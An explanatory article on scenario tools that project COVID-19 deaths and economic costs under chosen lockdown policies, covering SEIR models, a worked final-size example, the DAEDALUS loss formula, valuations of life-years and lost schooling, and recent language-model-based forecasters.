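# Tools that project COVID-19 deaths and economic costs under a chosen lockdown policy

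## What a lockdown scenario tool is

A lockdown scenario tool is a computer model with a simple interface, usually a web page, where a user picks restrictions for a country or region and sees how many deaths the model projects under them. Some tools also project the economic loss. Research groups put the first ones online in March 2020, when governments were closing schools and businesses against COVID-19 with little idea of how many lives a given closure would save or what it would cost. The newest, DAEDALUS Explore, became publicly available in 2026 and models possible future pandemics.

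Most of these tools use an SEIR model, a set of equations that tracks how people move through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. The equations represent a lockdown as a reduction in contact between people. A tool that also projects economic losses needs a second model, which estimates what businesses and schools produce when they are open and when they are closed.

### One session with DAEDALUS Explore

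Users of the Jameel Institute's *DAEDALUS Explore* choose five settings: country, disease, response, global vaccine investment and hospital surge capacity. The seven disease options are the SARS virus of 2004, three versions of COVID-19 (the original or "wild-type" virus, Delta and Omicron) and the influenza strains of 1918, 1957 and 2009. The chosen disease determines how fast the infection spreads, how long people stay ill and how many in each age group die.

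When a user chooses "Covid-19 wild-type" for the United Kingdom, the dashboard projects an outbreak of a new disease with the same biology, rather than replaying 2020. Doohan, Johnson and colleagues, in *Mitigating Future Respiratory Pandemics in Low-, Middle- and High-Income Countries*, ran the model behind the dashboard on six such diseases and called the work "a projection study, not a model-fitting exercise". They assumed that nobody was immune at the start and did not try to reproduce a past outbreak.

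The third setting, the response, is the lockdown policy. The options are no closures, school closures, business closures and elimination. Doohan and colleagues give the rules for four closely matching strategies. With no closures, every business and school stays open throughout. In the strategy that resembles "school closures", heavy restrictions on business begin when hospitals are nearly full and ease when occupancy falls to a quarter of capacity, but schools stay shut for the whole outbreak, as they did for long periods in Bangladesh and the Philippines. The strategy that resembles "business closures" uses the same hospital thresholds and restricts most businesses more severely in the heavy phase, but schools reopen in the lighter phases, roughly as in Britain and much of the European Union. Elimination is modelled on the approach of New Zealand and Singapore. Heavy closures start as soon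 as the government responds, ease once the epidemic would keep shrinking under lighter ones, and return if the epidemic starts to grow quickly again.

The user picks a rule, and the simulated epidemic determines when closures start and how long they last. By default, a response begins on day 30, or sooner if hospital demand crosses a threshold, and lasts at most 365 days, according to *Package 'daedalus'*, the manual by Gupte, Doohan and colleagues for the published version of the model.

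The remaining settings describe how well prepared the country was. According to the Jameel Institute's *General model description*, "none" for vaccine investment means that vaccination starts a year into the pandemic and stops at 40% of the population, while "high" means that it starts on day 100 and stops at 80%. Users can set the United Kingdom's hospital surge capacity from 20,400 to 88,300 beds. This capacity affects deaths because the model raises death rates by 160% once patients outnumber beds.

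The user then presses "Run" and gets estimates of infections, hospitalisations, deaths, vaccinations and economic losses, according to Imperial College London's *National responses informed by economics and behaviour*. An example that the Jameel Institute publishes with the software simulates the 1918 influenza in Canada with no response and gives a total loss of about $739 billion. Lost output accounts for $18.5 billion of that and lost schooling for $1.2 billion. The other $720 billion, 97% of the total, is the money value that the model assigns to the years of life lost. Halving that value would therefore nearly halve the total loss. Because the run includes no closures, the lost output comes entirely from workers who fell ill or died.

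One run means little by itself, so the user changes "no closures" to "business closures", keeps every other setting the same and runs the model again. Projected deaths should fall and projected lost output should rise, and the tool's purpose is to estimate these differences.

### The terms

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. R0 is its value at the start of an epidemic, when there is no immunity and people take no precautions. The Jameel Institute sets R0 at 1.58 for the 2009 influenza, 2.87 for the original COVID-19 virus and 5.94 for Omicron. After three rounds of infection, a thousand infections become about 23,600 if R is 2.87, but about 730 if it is 0.9. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. Reducing R from 2.87 to 1 means preventing about 65% of the infections that would otherwise happen.

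The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people, detected or not, who die. At a rate of 1%, a million infections mean 10,000 deaths. The case fatality rate, which news reports often gave in 2020, divides deaths by confirmed cases only. It is higher because testing misses many mild infections. COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people than to young ones, so the infection fatality rate depends on a country's age structure as well as on the virus.

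A non-pharmaceutical intervention, or NPI, is any measure against spread other than drugs and vaccines, from closing schools to ordering people to stay at home. Every tool needs an estimate of how much each measure reduces transmission. Prevent Epidemics' *Using evidence to turn measures on and off*, a policy simulator that the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives offered in 2020, uses 28% for cancelling mass gatherings, 37% for isolating the sick and quarantining their households, and 52% for quarantining everyone whom contact tracers find. These figures are assumptions, so moving the slider for a measure shows the consequences of its figure but doesn't test whether the figure is right.

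Voluntary distancing is the cut in contacts and spending that people make without an order. Frightened people stay away from restaurants whether or not the government shuts them, so an epidemic without a lockdown kills fewer people and does more economic damage than a model that assumes unchanged behaviour would indicate. A tool that leaves out voluntary distancing therefore overstates both the lives a lockdown saves and the economic losses it causes. The DAEDALUS Explore form has no setting for it, but the underlying software has an optional one, which Gupte and colleagues label experimental. They warn that switching it on lowers deaths and costs without counting any economic or social harm from the changed behaviour.

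A counterfactual is a course of events that did not happen, estimated for comparison with what did, such as Britain in 2020 with a lockdown one week earlier. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so any claim that a lockdown saved a certain number of lives depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the lockdown.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast estimates what will happen. A scenario projection estimates what would happen if a stated policy and other stated conditions held, without claiming that they will. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues acknowledge in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* that the two are not sharply distinct, but in practice modellers build and use them differently. The United States had a collaborative project for each. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, started in April 2020, collected predictions of cases, hospitalisations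 and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Beyond a few weeks, too much depends on how people will behave and which variants will appear for forecasts to be reliable. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, started in December 2020, produced projections for 12 to 52 weeks ahead by specifying assumptions about some of those unknowns. In each round, teams modelled four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as a new variant's transmissibility, with two levels of another.

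A forecast is better than a scenario tool for planning next week's hospital shifts, but it is less suited to choosing a policy because it already includes a guess about what the policy will be. Greater accuracy does not fix this. Suppose a governor reads a forecast of 500 deaths next month. The forecasters may have assumed that the governor would issue a stay-at-home order once hospitals filled, in which case the 500 deaths already reflect the order's effect. The governor cannot tell from the number how many people would die without the order, or how many an earlier order would save. If the governor reacts to the forecast by doing something the forecasters did not expect, the forecast will be wrong even if they understood the epidemic well.

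The governor needs a separate projection for each policy under consideration, with everything else equal. In spring 2020 the COVID-19 Simulator, a web tool from Massachusetts General Hospital and the Georgia Institute of Technology, made such projections for Georgia, which had let some businesses reopen on 27 April. Harvard Medical School's *Simulating Distance* reports the results. Lifting restrictions gradually over the following month could lead to more than 23,000 deaths, and keeping them until July to about 2,000. A stricter four-week lockdown might allow businesses to open as soon as 25 May. The useful figure is the difference of some 21,000 deaths between the first two policies. Georgia could follow only one of them, so no later death count could confirm that difference directly.

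Scenario projections are hard to evaluate because they depend on stated conditions. Howerton and colleagues distinguish two reasons a projection can miss: the conditions didn't hold, or the model would have been wrong even if they had. The first happened to the Scenario Modeling Hub when the Omicron variant made a whole round of projections obsolete before the hub released it. That isn't evidence against the models, but modellers can excuse almost any miss by pointing to a condition that changed. A fair test therefore has to judge a model on the places and weeks in which the conditions roughly held.

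Many of the tools come with a disclaimer like the one from Prevent Epidemics, which writes that its simulator is "not a forecasting tool". These disclaimers are accurate, but they are easy to forget when looking at a chart that shows dates and a final death toll.

### Who built the tools

Covid-19 Scenarios, from a group at the University of Basel, went online on 9 March 2020. Users could edit nearly every assumption, including the severity of the disease in each age group, and the tool projected cases, hospital and intensive-care demand, and deaths. The COVID-19 Simulator followed that spring and projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths in the American states under policies of different strength and length. Neither tool estimated economic costs. In the Georgia comparison, for example, a reader can see that restrictions until July mean far fewer deaths, but not what the ten extra weeks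 would cost the state.

RAND (2020), an American policy research organisation, announced a tool on 4 May that let state officials choose among five portfolios of measures. The mildest closed only schools. The strictest also closed bars, restaurants and non-essential businesses, banned large events and ordered everyone except essential workers to stay at home. For each portfolio, the tool projected changes in infections, deaths, hospital capacity and gross state income, so officials could compare lifting one layer of restrictions with lifting several. In March 2021, researchers at the University of Melbourne published Pandemic Tradeoffs, which compared the health and economic losses from policies in Australia.

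The DAEDALUS model also dates from the COVID-19 years, when Imperial College researchers first used it to work out which British industries could stay open without overfilling the hospitals, while losing as little output as possible. The Jameel Institute, a research centre for disease analysis at Imperial, then turned it into a public dashboard through an initiative on the economics of pandemic preparedness. The institute runs the initiative with Griffin Catalyst, the philanthropic organisation of the American financier Kenneth C. Griffin; the charity Community Jameel; and PREPARE, Singapore's epidemic research programme. Community Jameel (2025) describes a preview in London on 19 November 2025. The dashboard launched in Singapore in 2026, covering 67 countries. MedTech Spectrum's *Jameel Institute Launches Pandemic Preparedness Decision-Making Tool DAEDALUS Explore in Singapore* says that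 it is intended for policymakers, researchers and the general public, and that they need no modelling experience.

### What the evidence has to settle

If a tool projects 2,000 deaths under a policy, the actual toll should be close to that when a government adopts the policy and the other conditions hold. The projected economic cost should be checked for accuracy in the same way.

A tool can be wrong about the level of deaths and still rank policies correctly if the error affects them all alike. This is less likely when the tool weighs deaths against economic costs. A tool that doubles every death toll also doubles the lives that a lockdown appears to save but leaves the lockdown's cost unchanged, which can make a poor policy look good. The ranking also depends on the user's values. Doohan and colleagues found that strict closures were more likely to minimise total losses when the disease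 was severe, when the country was rich and when the user put a high value on a year of life. The Jameel Institute's *Comparing response strategies under uncertainty and valuations* shows users how to test this for a COVID-like outbreak in Thailand. It runs the model 100 times each with no closures and with business closures, using contact patterns from randomly drawn countries, then varies the value of a life-year and counts how often each policy has the lower total cost.

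Whether these tools improved decisions is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it requires a record of what officials saw, what they chose and what they would have chosen otherwise. MedTech Spectrum lists the UK Health Security Agency, the British Treasury, health ministries and the vaccine funder CEPI among the bodies that DAEDALUS serves, and in 2020 the Epidemic Forecasting project was one of several groups that took models directly to governments. Use alone is weak evidence of better decisions, since a minister may consult a tool and then do what they had already decided to do.

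## How a tool turns a lockdown into deaths

A lockdown tool simulates how many people catch the virus each day, then applies a probability of death to those infected. Restrictions lower infections by reducing contact between people. Tools represent this reduction differently, and a modest difference in its assumed size can double the projected death toll.

### The SEIR equations

For a population of N people, a basic SEIR model with deaths has five equations:

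- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − σE
- dI/dt = σE − γI
- dRec/dt = (1 − f)γI
- dD/dt = fγI

S, E, I, Rec and D are the numbers of susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and dead people. Rec replaces the textbook R, which is also the symbol for the reproduction number. Exposed people carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Each equation gives the daily change in one of the five numbers.

The transmission rate, β (beta), is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. As immunity spreads, only a share S/N of contacts can lead to infection, so there are βSI/N new infections a day. Exposed people become infectious at the rate σ (sigma), so the average latent period is 1/σ days. Infectious people recover or die at the rate γ (gamma), so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The infection fatality rate is f. Since one infectious person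 in a fully susceptible population infects β people a day for 1/γ days, R0 equals β/γ.

The Jameel Institute gives the original COVID-19 virus a latent period of 4.6 days and, for people with symptoms, an infectious period of 4 days. With an R0 of 2.87, β is 2.87/4, or about 0.72. On a day with 1,000 infectious people in an almost entirely susceptible population, about 720 people catch the virus and about 250 of the 1,000 recover or die. Infections double roughly every 4.3 days.

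### A worked example

Suppose COVID-19 spreads through a population of ten million with an R0 of 2.87 and an infection fatality rate of 0.7%, and measures cut all contacts by the same share until the epidemic ends. Calculating daily infections takes a computer, but a short formula gives the total.

Susceptible people catch the virus at a rate of βSI/N per day, and infectious people recover or die at a rate of γI per day. Dividing the first rate by the second removes both time and I, and leaves R × S/N new infections for each person who recovers or dies. The susceptible share therefore shrinks exponentially as the share of people who have recovered or died grows. At the end nobody is still exposed or infectious, so the share z of people who ever caught the virus satisfies the final-size equation:

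1 − z = e^(−Rz)

The left side is the share who escaped infection. On the right, Rz is the average number of infectious contacts per person over the whole epidemic, and e^(−Rz) is the chance of having none if contacts happen at random. The latent period does not appear because it changes how fast the epidemic spreads but not how many people it infects.

R is R0 times the share of contacts that remain, so without measures it is 2.87. A first guess of 0.9 for z gives 1 − e^(−2.87 × 0.9) = 0.924. Putting 0.924 back in gives 0.930, and the next round gives 0.931, where the value settles. So 93.1% of ten million people catch the virus, and 0.7% of those, about 65,200, die. The same calculation for other cuts in contacts gives:

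| Cut in contacts | R | Share infected | Deaths while measures last | Most people infected at once | Total deaths if contacts then return to normal and the virus comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 93.1% | 65,200 | 2,840,000 | 65,200 |
| 40% | 1.72 | 70.1% | 49,100 | 1,040,000 | 49,100 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 53.8% | 37,600 | 515,000 | 52,100 |
| 60% | 1.15 | 24.6% | 17,200 | 87,000 | 61,400 |
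| 70% | 0.86 | near zero | very few | shrinks from the start | about 65,000 |

If measures cut contacts by 60%, 17,200 people die. If the same measures cut contacts by only 50%, 37,600 die, 2.2 times as many. The difference is large because the size of an epidemic depends on how far R exceeds 1. R exceeds 1 by 0.148 with a 60% cut and by 0.435 with a 50% cut.

The last column shows how much depends on what follows the lockdown. With a 50% cut in contacts, 46% of people never catch the virus. Once contacts return to normal, each new case infects about 1.3 others (2.87 × 0.46), so one infected traveller can start another wave. A 60% cut leaves more people susceptible, so the second wave is larger. A 70% cut leaves nearly everyone susceptible, and the whole epidemic is still to come. The low death tolls in the middle of the table last only if a vaccine or better treatment arrives before the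 measures end, or if the country keeps the virus out.

### Lockdown as a multiplier

Covid-19 Scenarios lets the user set a start date, an end date and an effectiveness between 0 and 1 for each measure. The tool multiplies the transmission rate by 1 minus the effectiveness of each active measure, so two active measures with effectiveness e₁ and e₂ give a transmission rate of β = R0 × γ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂). It also varies transmission with the seasons.

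*EpiPolicy* (Mai, Mannino and colleagues, 2021), a tool from New York University Abu Dhabi, also combines measures by multiplying the shares of transmission that remain under each. In its example, social distancing cuts transmission by 20% and masks cut it by 60%, so together they cut it by 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68%. This rule treats the measures as independent. At an R0 of 2.87, a 68% cut brings R to 0.92 and the epidemic shrinks. If the two measures partly prevent the same infections and together cut transmission by only 62%, R is 1.09 and the epidemic grows.

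Projected deaths also change sharply with the chosen policy in EpiPolicy's demonstration, which uses an invented country of about a million people with a slow vaccination drive. Ending all other measures after four months leads to about 660,000 infections and 591 deaths within the year, while keeping them at half strength leads to 5,818 infections and 7 deaths.

The same entry can mean different things in different tools. *COVID-19 Decision-Analysis Tool* (Singh, Tatapudi and colleagues), a simulator for New York State, also takes a weekly contact reduction between 0 and 1. Here, 1 means the lowest transmission rate that New York reached under its stay-at-home order, rather than no contact, and 0.5 means halfway between that rate and the normal one. If the order had brought R from 2.87 to 0.8, entering 0.5 would give an R of 1.84, which in the worked example would mean about 52,000 deaths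 instead of 37,600.

Their manual also tells users to enter 0.5 for a rota that keeps half of all staff at home. This is a rough approximation, because the rota doesn't change contacts at home or in shops, while each worker meets about half as many colleagues on half as many days.

Like the Prevent Epidemics sliders, Covid-19 Scenarios does not check the number that the user enters. Its developers fitted only three quantities to each region's data: R0, the date the outbreak began and the size of the first cluster. They wrote that the model had many more parameters than the data had features, so fitting more would have produced a false match. Users can partly address this by entering ranges, from which the tool draws ten random combinations by default. It then shows the median result and the spread from the 20th to the 80th percentile. In the worked example, a range of 50% to 60% for the cut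 would produce death tolls from 17,200 to 37,600, which reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

### Contacts by age and workplace

DAEDALUS divides the population into 49 groups and replaces the single transmission rate with contacts between them. Four of the groups are children under 5, people aged 5 to 20, adults aged 20 to 65 without a job, and people over 65. The other 45 are the workers in each of 45 economic sectors.

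The model adds up three sources of infection:

- **Community:** people infect each other at rates that depend on how often their age groups meet.
- **Work:** infectious workers infect other workers.
- **Customers:** infectious members of the public infect the staff who serve them.

In all three, infectious people without symptoms pass on the virus 58% as readily as people with symptoms.

A lockdown changes two numbers in these calculations. Closing a sector lowers Φ (phi), which scales the infections its workers catch from colleagues and customers. General social distancing lowers β, which scales all three sources of infection. Closing every restaurant therefore protects waiters and cooks but doesn't change infection within households. Having two numbers lets a user compare closing restaurants with closing factories, which a single multiplier does not. It also limits the reduction a user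 can attribute to business closures alone.

The model requires a contact rate for each pair of groups, but Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* that many populations have no representative contact survey.

Modellers who use contact tables still start from R0 and work backwards to the chance of infection per contact. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) does this for Italy by combining contacts at home, work, school and in the community into one table by age. The table's largest eigenvalue, about 13.9, is roughly the average number of daily contacts per infectious person once the mix of ages among the infected has settled. For a hypothetical virus with an R0 of 2.5 and an infectious period of 5 days, the chance of infection per contact is 2.5 / (5 × 13.9), or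 0.036. Closing schools removes contacts from the table, which lowers the eigenvalue and R in the same proportion.

In a simulation without vaccines or restrictions, 80.4% of Italians caught the virus, while the final-size equation gives 89% for an R0 of 2.5. The simulated figure is probably lower because people with many contacts catch the virus early and become immune, which slows the spread among everyone else. The equation therefore overstates how many people would die without a lockdown, and so how many lives a lockdown could save.

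### From infection to death

DAEDALUS moves infected people through further states at rates that depend on age, whereas the worked example gives everyone the same risk of dying. For the original virus, 59.5% of infected people develop symptoms. People over 65 with symptoms recover at 1/4 per day and enter hospital at 1/15 per day, so about 21% of them enter hospital. Hospital patients in this age group recover at 1/16.9 per day and die at 1/41.6 per day, so about 29% of them die. Multiplying the three shares gives an infection fatality rate of about 3.6% for people over 65. In these equations people die only after entering hospital, so the model has no separate route for deaths at home or in a care home.

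DAEDALUS and Covid-19 Scenarios both raise the death rate when hospital beds run out. Covid-19 Scenarios does this by moving critically ill patients who find no intensive-care bed into a deadlier overflow state. In DAEDALUS, doubling the death rate of hospitalized patients over 65 would raise the share who die from 29% to 45%. The share would not double because patients would still recover at the same rate.

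A lockdown therefore saves lives both by preventing infections and by keeping hospital beds free. If 2% of the people infected at any moment need a bed, the worked example would require about 57,000 beds at the peak without measures, 10,300 with a 50% cut in contacts and 1,700 with a 60% cut. The lowest surge capacity that DAEDALUS Explore offers for the United Kingdom is about 3,000 beds per ten million people. The number of beds needed would stay below that limit with the 60% cut but would be more than three times the limit with the 50% cut, so the gap between the two death tolls would be wider than the table shows.

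**Waning immunity** matters more the longer a simulation runs. In DAEDALUS, immunity from infection lasts 365 days on average and is lost at a constant rate, so about 39% of recovered people lose it within six months. Covid-19 Scenarios launched without reinfection because its developers judged that it would matter little early in the pandemic. That is reasonable for a first wave of a few months, but over several years waning keeps infections going, so the epidemic has no final size. With an R0 of 2.87, immunity that lasts a year on average, and no vaccine or restrictions, infections settle at about 64% of the population each year. In DAEDALUS, an unvaccinated person faces the same risk in a second infection as in the first, so at a fatality rate of 0.7% the worked example would settle at about 45,000 deaths a year.

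**Seeding** is the choice of how many people carry the virus at the start. DAEDALUS begins with one infection per ten million people. Starting with ten per ten million would bring the epidemic forward by about two weeks at the early growth rate. This would not change the result of the final-size equation, but it would change the effect of a lockdown with a fixed start date. By day 30, the latest default start in DAEDALUS, the larger seed would have produced ten times as many infections. The seed matters much less for a lockdown that starts when hospitals reach a set occupancy, because an earlier epidemic also triggers the lockdown earlier.

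### Effects learned from past policies

A model can also estimate the effect of a lockdown from countries that have tried one. *When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) does this with daily deaths in 170 countries up to 8 May 2020, 35 characteristics of each country, such as median age and population density, and nine indicators of its policy, such as school closures and travel restrictions.

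One method has two layers. Each is a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that predicts an unknown case from similar known ones and gives a range of uncertainty. The upper layer estimates the contact rate, and therefore R, from a country's characteristics and policy. The lower layer predicts the death curve, starting from an SEIR curve with that contact rate and correcting it as data on actual deaths come in. To project deaths in Norway under looser rules, for example, the model would draw on data from Sweden.

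The user of such a model chooses a policy but doesn't have to enter its effect. For the United Kingdom, one such model projected that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 13,827 deaths by 8 May, and that locking down a week later would have added 22,405. The model also forecast well. Its two-week projection of American deaths on 25 April missed by 611, while the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) missed by 5,091. But that accuracy was measured under policies that governments adopted, not for the British counterfactuals.

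The learned effect of a restriction is also hard to separate from other changes at the time. Governments impose restrictions when deaths are climbing, often several at once, and a model's estimate of the effect of a stay-at-home order may include the effect of voluntary distancing in the same weeks.

Later projects replaced Gaussian processes with neural networks. In *Pandemic Resilience*, a 2023 report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, O'Sullivan, Hupert and colleagues combined neural networks with two other kinds of model. The combined model uses the level of restrictions to predict both the epidemic and economic indicators. Its average error was at least 50% lower than that of the individual models.

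### Language models and AI-written forecasts

The most accurate new AI forecasters do not take a lockdown policy as an input. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and keeps rewriting the most promising versions. They tested the system retrospectively on US COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, using data that included later corrections. Its forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC hub's combined forecast (lower is better).

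Martinson et al. (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that, in a live test during the 2025–26 season, a combination of AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus.

The Google programs of 2025 used only past admissions and population figures, so users cannot enter a lockdown. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) points out that two scenarios that differ only in next month's policy share the same past, so a program that uses only past data must give both the same forecast.

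Three systems from 2026 accept a chosen policy, each by one of the routes that the older tools use. Gozzi and colleagues connected an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, to an ordinary epidemic simulator. The user describes a scenario in plain language, and the agent writes the settings, runs the model and reports the results. In their test, they asked only for reduced school and workplace contacts "for a few months". In the published run the agent chose a 70% cut at school and a 30% cut at work, from 20 March to 15 May, and in other runs it chose different sizes and durations. A user who does not specify the effect of a lockdown therefore gets the agent's guess, and a ten-point difference in that effect can double the deaths. The framework saves every setting in a readable file, so a careful user can find the guess and change it.

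Mao and colleagues used a language model to estimate the change in contacts. For each week, they gave the model a person's age and list of contacts from pre-pandemic French contact diaries, along with the restrictions in force and the state of the epidemic. The model's output was the list of contacts the person would keep. They grouped these outputs by age, used them in a conventional simulation of COVID-19 in France, and included the simulation's results in the next week's prompts. With three different language models, the estimates of average daily contacts in the first lockdown ranged from 3.15 to 3.74, compared with 12.67 before the pandemic and 3.44 in an estimate from mobility data.

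Mao and colleagues then projected France's hospital admissions in autumn 2020 from the actual sequence of policies. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. The model projected 45.8% more admissions over four weeks if France had kept its October rules instead of imposing a second lockdown. It also projected that closing schools as the lockdown eased would have cut admissions by 11.4%.

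The language models may have learned about the French lockdowns from their training texts. Mao and colleagues got similar results whether they hid or revealed the dates and the name of the disease, but they acknowledge that only a new epidemic could show whether the models relied on what they had learned.

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, return to learning the effect of measures from data. Their neural network takes the current state of several regions and a proposed set of measures, and predicts each region's next state. A language model proposes the measures and revises them after seeing the projected results. In simulations, they report up to 59% fewer hospitalisations than in their comparison cases. The network has the same problem as the 2020 model, because it learned from epidemics in which governments were already reacting to the numbers.

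*SL-BiLEM* (2026) uses language models only to extract policy events from laws, news and World Health Organization reports. A separate, transparent model makes the projections, so the results are easier to reproduce.

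## How a tool turns a lockdown into an economic cost

Some tools show the projected economic loss next to the death toll. Others also put a money value on the deaths, so users can add the two and look for the policy with the lowest total.

### The DAEDALUS sum

DAEDALUS produces a single total. Doohan and colleagues define it as:

total loss = (life-years lost × value of a life-year) + lost output + (school-years lost × value of a school-year)

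For a virus like the original COVID-19 in high-income countries, the average total cost was 96.2% of annual GDP with no closures and 56.4% with business closures. Lost life-years made up 87.9 percentage points of the total without closures and 31.3 points with them. Business closures therefore saved life-years worth 56.6% of GDP, at an extra cost of 16.8% of GDP in lost output and schooling.

These are averages over 5,000 invented countries, each combining population, economic and contact data drawn at random from real high-income countries. The medians are almost equal, at 48.6% without closures and 49.5% with them. A minority of countries with very high death tolls raise the average without closures, so the case for closing businesses depends largely on avoiding those outcomes.

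### Lost output

Each of the model's 45 economic sectors has a normal daily gross value added, which is its output minus the inputs it buys. On any day of the simulation, a sector produces:

normal daily output × openness × share of staff able to work

Openness runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). For each day, the model adds up the 45 results and subtracts the total from normal output. The lost output is the sum of these daily shortfalls over the whole simulation.

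Doohan and colleagues took the openness figures from what governments did during COVID-19. Hotels and restaurants are 10% open in the heavy phase of business closures and 85% open in the light phase. Construction is 56% open in the heavy phase and 92% in the light phase, and finance is 95% open in the heavy phase and 96% in the light phase.

Suppose a country has a GDP of $300 billion, of which hotels and restaurants produce 3% and construction 6%. Hotels and restaurants normally produce $24.7 million a day. With 10% openness and 2% of staff off sick, their daily output falls by $22.2 million to $2.4 million. Construction normally produces twice as much, $49.3 million a day, but it stays more than half open, so it also loses $22.2 million of output a day.

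In the formula, output falls in exact proportion to the drop in openness. If a building firm catches up on delayed work in the autumn, the formula still counts that work as lost, which overstates the cost. The formula also treats each sector separately, which understates the cost. If construction stops, cement makers lose customers, but in the model they produce as much as before unless the policy closes them too.

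Doohan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model links between sectors, international trade, or changes in prices and capital. Their estimate of the loss from a British lockdown is therefore the same whether or not Britain's trading partners also lock down. They also assume that a restaurant that goes bankrupt produces normally again once restrictions end, so the only lasting economic damage they count is from lost schooling.

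A function in the software manual by Gupte and colleagues estimates how much of the loss falls on the government. By default, it assumes that the state compensates 20% of economic losses and collects 35% of output in tax. If output fell by $15 billion, the government would pay $3 billion in support and lose $5.25 billion in revenue. Adding these amounts to the lost output would count the same money twice, because they only determine who bears the loss.

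### Customers who stay away without an order

The Jameel Institute's October 2025 description of DAEDALUS attributes lost output only to closures and to workers who are ill, isolating, in hospital or dead. The model does not count output lost to voluntary falls in demand. Doohan and colleagues state that they did not consider changes in consumption.

The model attributes the whole fall in restaurant output during a lockdown to the lockdown order. If frightened customers would have cut output by 30% anyway, an order that leaves it at 10% of normal costs 60% of normal output, but the model counts 90%.

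The software's experimental setting for voluntary distancing doesn't solve this. In the older of its two versions, with the default values, the setting cuts transmission by 8% at 100 deaths a day and by 51% at 1,000 deaths a day, but it doesn't reduce spending. A fair comparison needs a model in which caution lowers both infections and spending.

### The value of a life-year

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,090 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10.9 million to prevent one expected death. The Jameel Institute warns that people often misunderstand this concept, which is not the value of saving a particular person from certain death.

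Doohan and colleagues use $10.9 million for the United States and adjust it for other countries by income:

value of a statistical life = $10.9 million × (GDP per head / $60,362)^0.85

The $60,362 is American GDP per head. The exponent is called the income elasticity, and it makes the value about 0.85% lower when income is 1% lower. A country with a GDP per head of $30,000 gets a value of $6.0 million. Below a GDP per head of $8,809, the value falls in direct proportion to income.

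The choice of elasticity matters most in poorer countries. For a country with one-fifth of American income, the formula gives a value of $2.8 million per death prevented. A 2019 review by Lisa Robinson and colleagues recommended elasticities between 1.0 and 1.4, according to *The value of longevity* (2022). Those would lower the value to between $2.2 million and $1.1 million, so a lockdown there would have to prevent up to two and a half times as many deaths to justify the same cost.

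Doohan and colleagues calculate the value of a life-year by dividing the value of a statistical life by the population's average remaining life expectancy. If that average is 40 years, a life-year in the country with $30,000 per head is worth about $150,000.

The published software uses a much lower figure. The Jameel Institute values a life-year at one year's national income per head, adjusted for local prices, which gives about $30,000 for the same country. The institute says it chose this method because it works for many countries with public data, and users can replace the values with their own.

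This fivefold difference is large enough to change which policy has the lower total loss. If each life-year in the study of high-income countries were worth a fifth as much, the average total loss would be about 26% of GDP with no closures and 31% with business closures.

Another important choice is whether to value deaths or life-years. Preventing the death of an 85-year-old counts as much as preventing that of a child if every death has the same value, but much less if every life-year does. The software's values for China are $1.32 million for a child under 5 and $177,000 for someone over 65. Because COVID-19 mostly kills old people, valuing life-years usually makes lockdowns look less worthwhile. Abelson (2025) treats the choice as a practical one that policymakers have to make for each use.

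The October 2025 description of the formula multiplies life-years lost by the value of a whole life, which counts the length of life twice. The study by Doohan and colleagues and the software's guide to life values avoid this, so users who copy the formula may want to check which version they have.

### Lost schooling

Children who miss school are likely to earn less as adults. In the Jameel Institute's *Value of educational time lost*, the value of a school-year is:

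national income per head × present value of future working years × 8%

The 8% is the assumed increase in earnings from one more year of education. The present value is a sum over 45 years of work from the age of 20, discounted at 3% a year back to the age of 12.5. Discounting reduces the 45 years to the equivalent of about 19.6. Multiplying 19.6 by 8% gives 1.57, so a lost school-year costs about one and a half times annual income per head.

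In a country of ten million people with a GDP of $30,000 per head, a full year without any teaching would cost about $47,000 per child. With 1.7 million school-age children, the total would be $80 billion, or 27% of GDP. Doohan and colleagues also use 27% for high-income countries. They use 67% for upper-middle-income countries and 107% for poorer ones, partly because children make up more of the population there.

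Doohan and colleagues assume that remote teaching replaces one-third of what children would learn in class, and that closed schools stay 10% open for children who need to attend. Closing schools for 60 days would then cost the example country about $7.9 billion. They count the education sector's output as normal throughout, so school closures add to lost schooling but not to lost output.

The estimate leaves out any catching up after schools reopen, which would lower the loss. It also discounts future earnings but not future life-years. Discounting life-years at the same 3% rate would count ten of them as 8.5, which would slightly weaken the case for closures.

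Other methods give larger losses. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *COVID* (2020) estimated that American students in grades 1 to 12 had lost between $43,000 and $57,000 each in future earnings by 1 October 2020. It put the cost of each infection in September at $38,315, including the value of lives lost, and estimated that closing schools for October was worthwhile if more than 0.355 new infections were expected per student. Multiplying these two figures gives an implied loss of about $13,600 per student for the month. The DAEDALUS formula gives about $5,300 for the same month at an American income of $60,362, after allowing for remote teaching.

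The cost per infection in March was $329,942. At that value, the threshold would have been about 0.04 infections prevented per student. Closing schools could therefore have been reasonable in March but not in October, even if it prevented the same number of infections.

### Other ways to measure the cost

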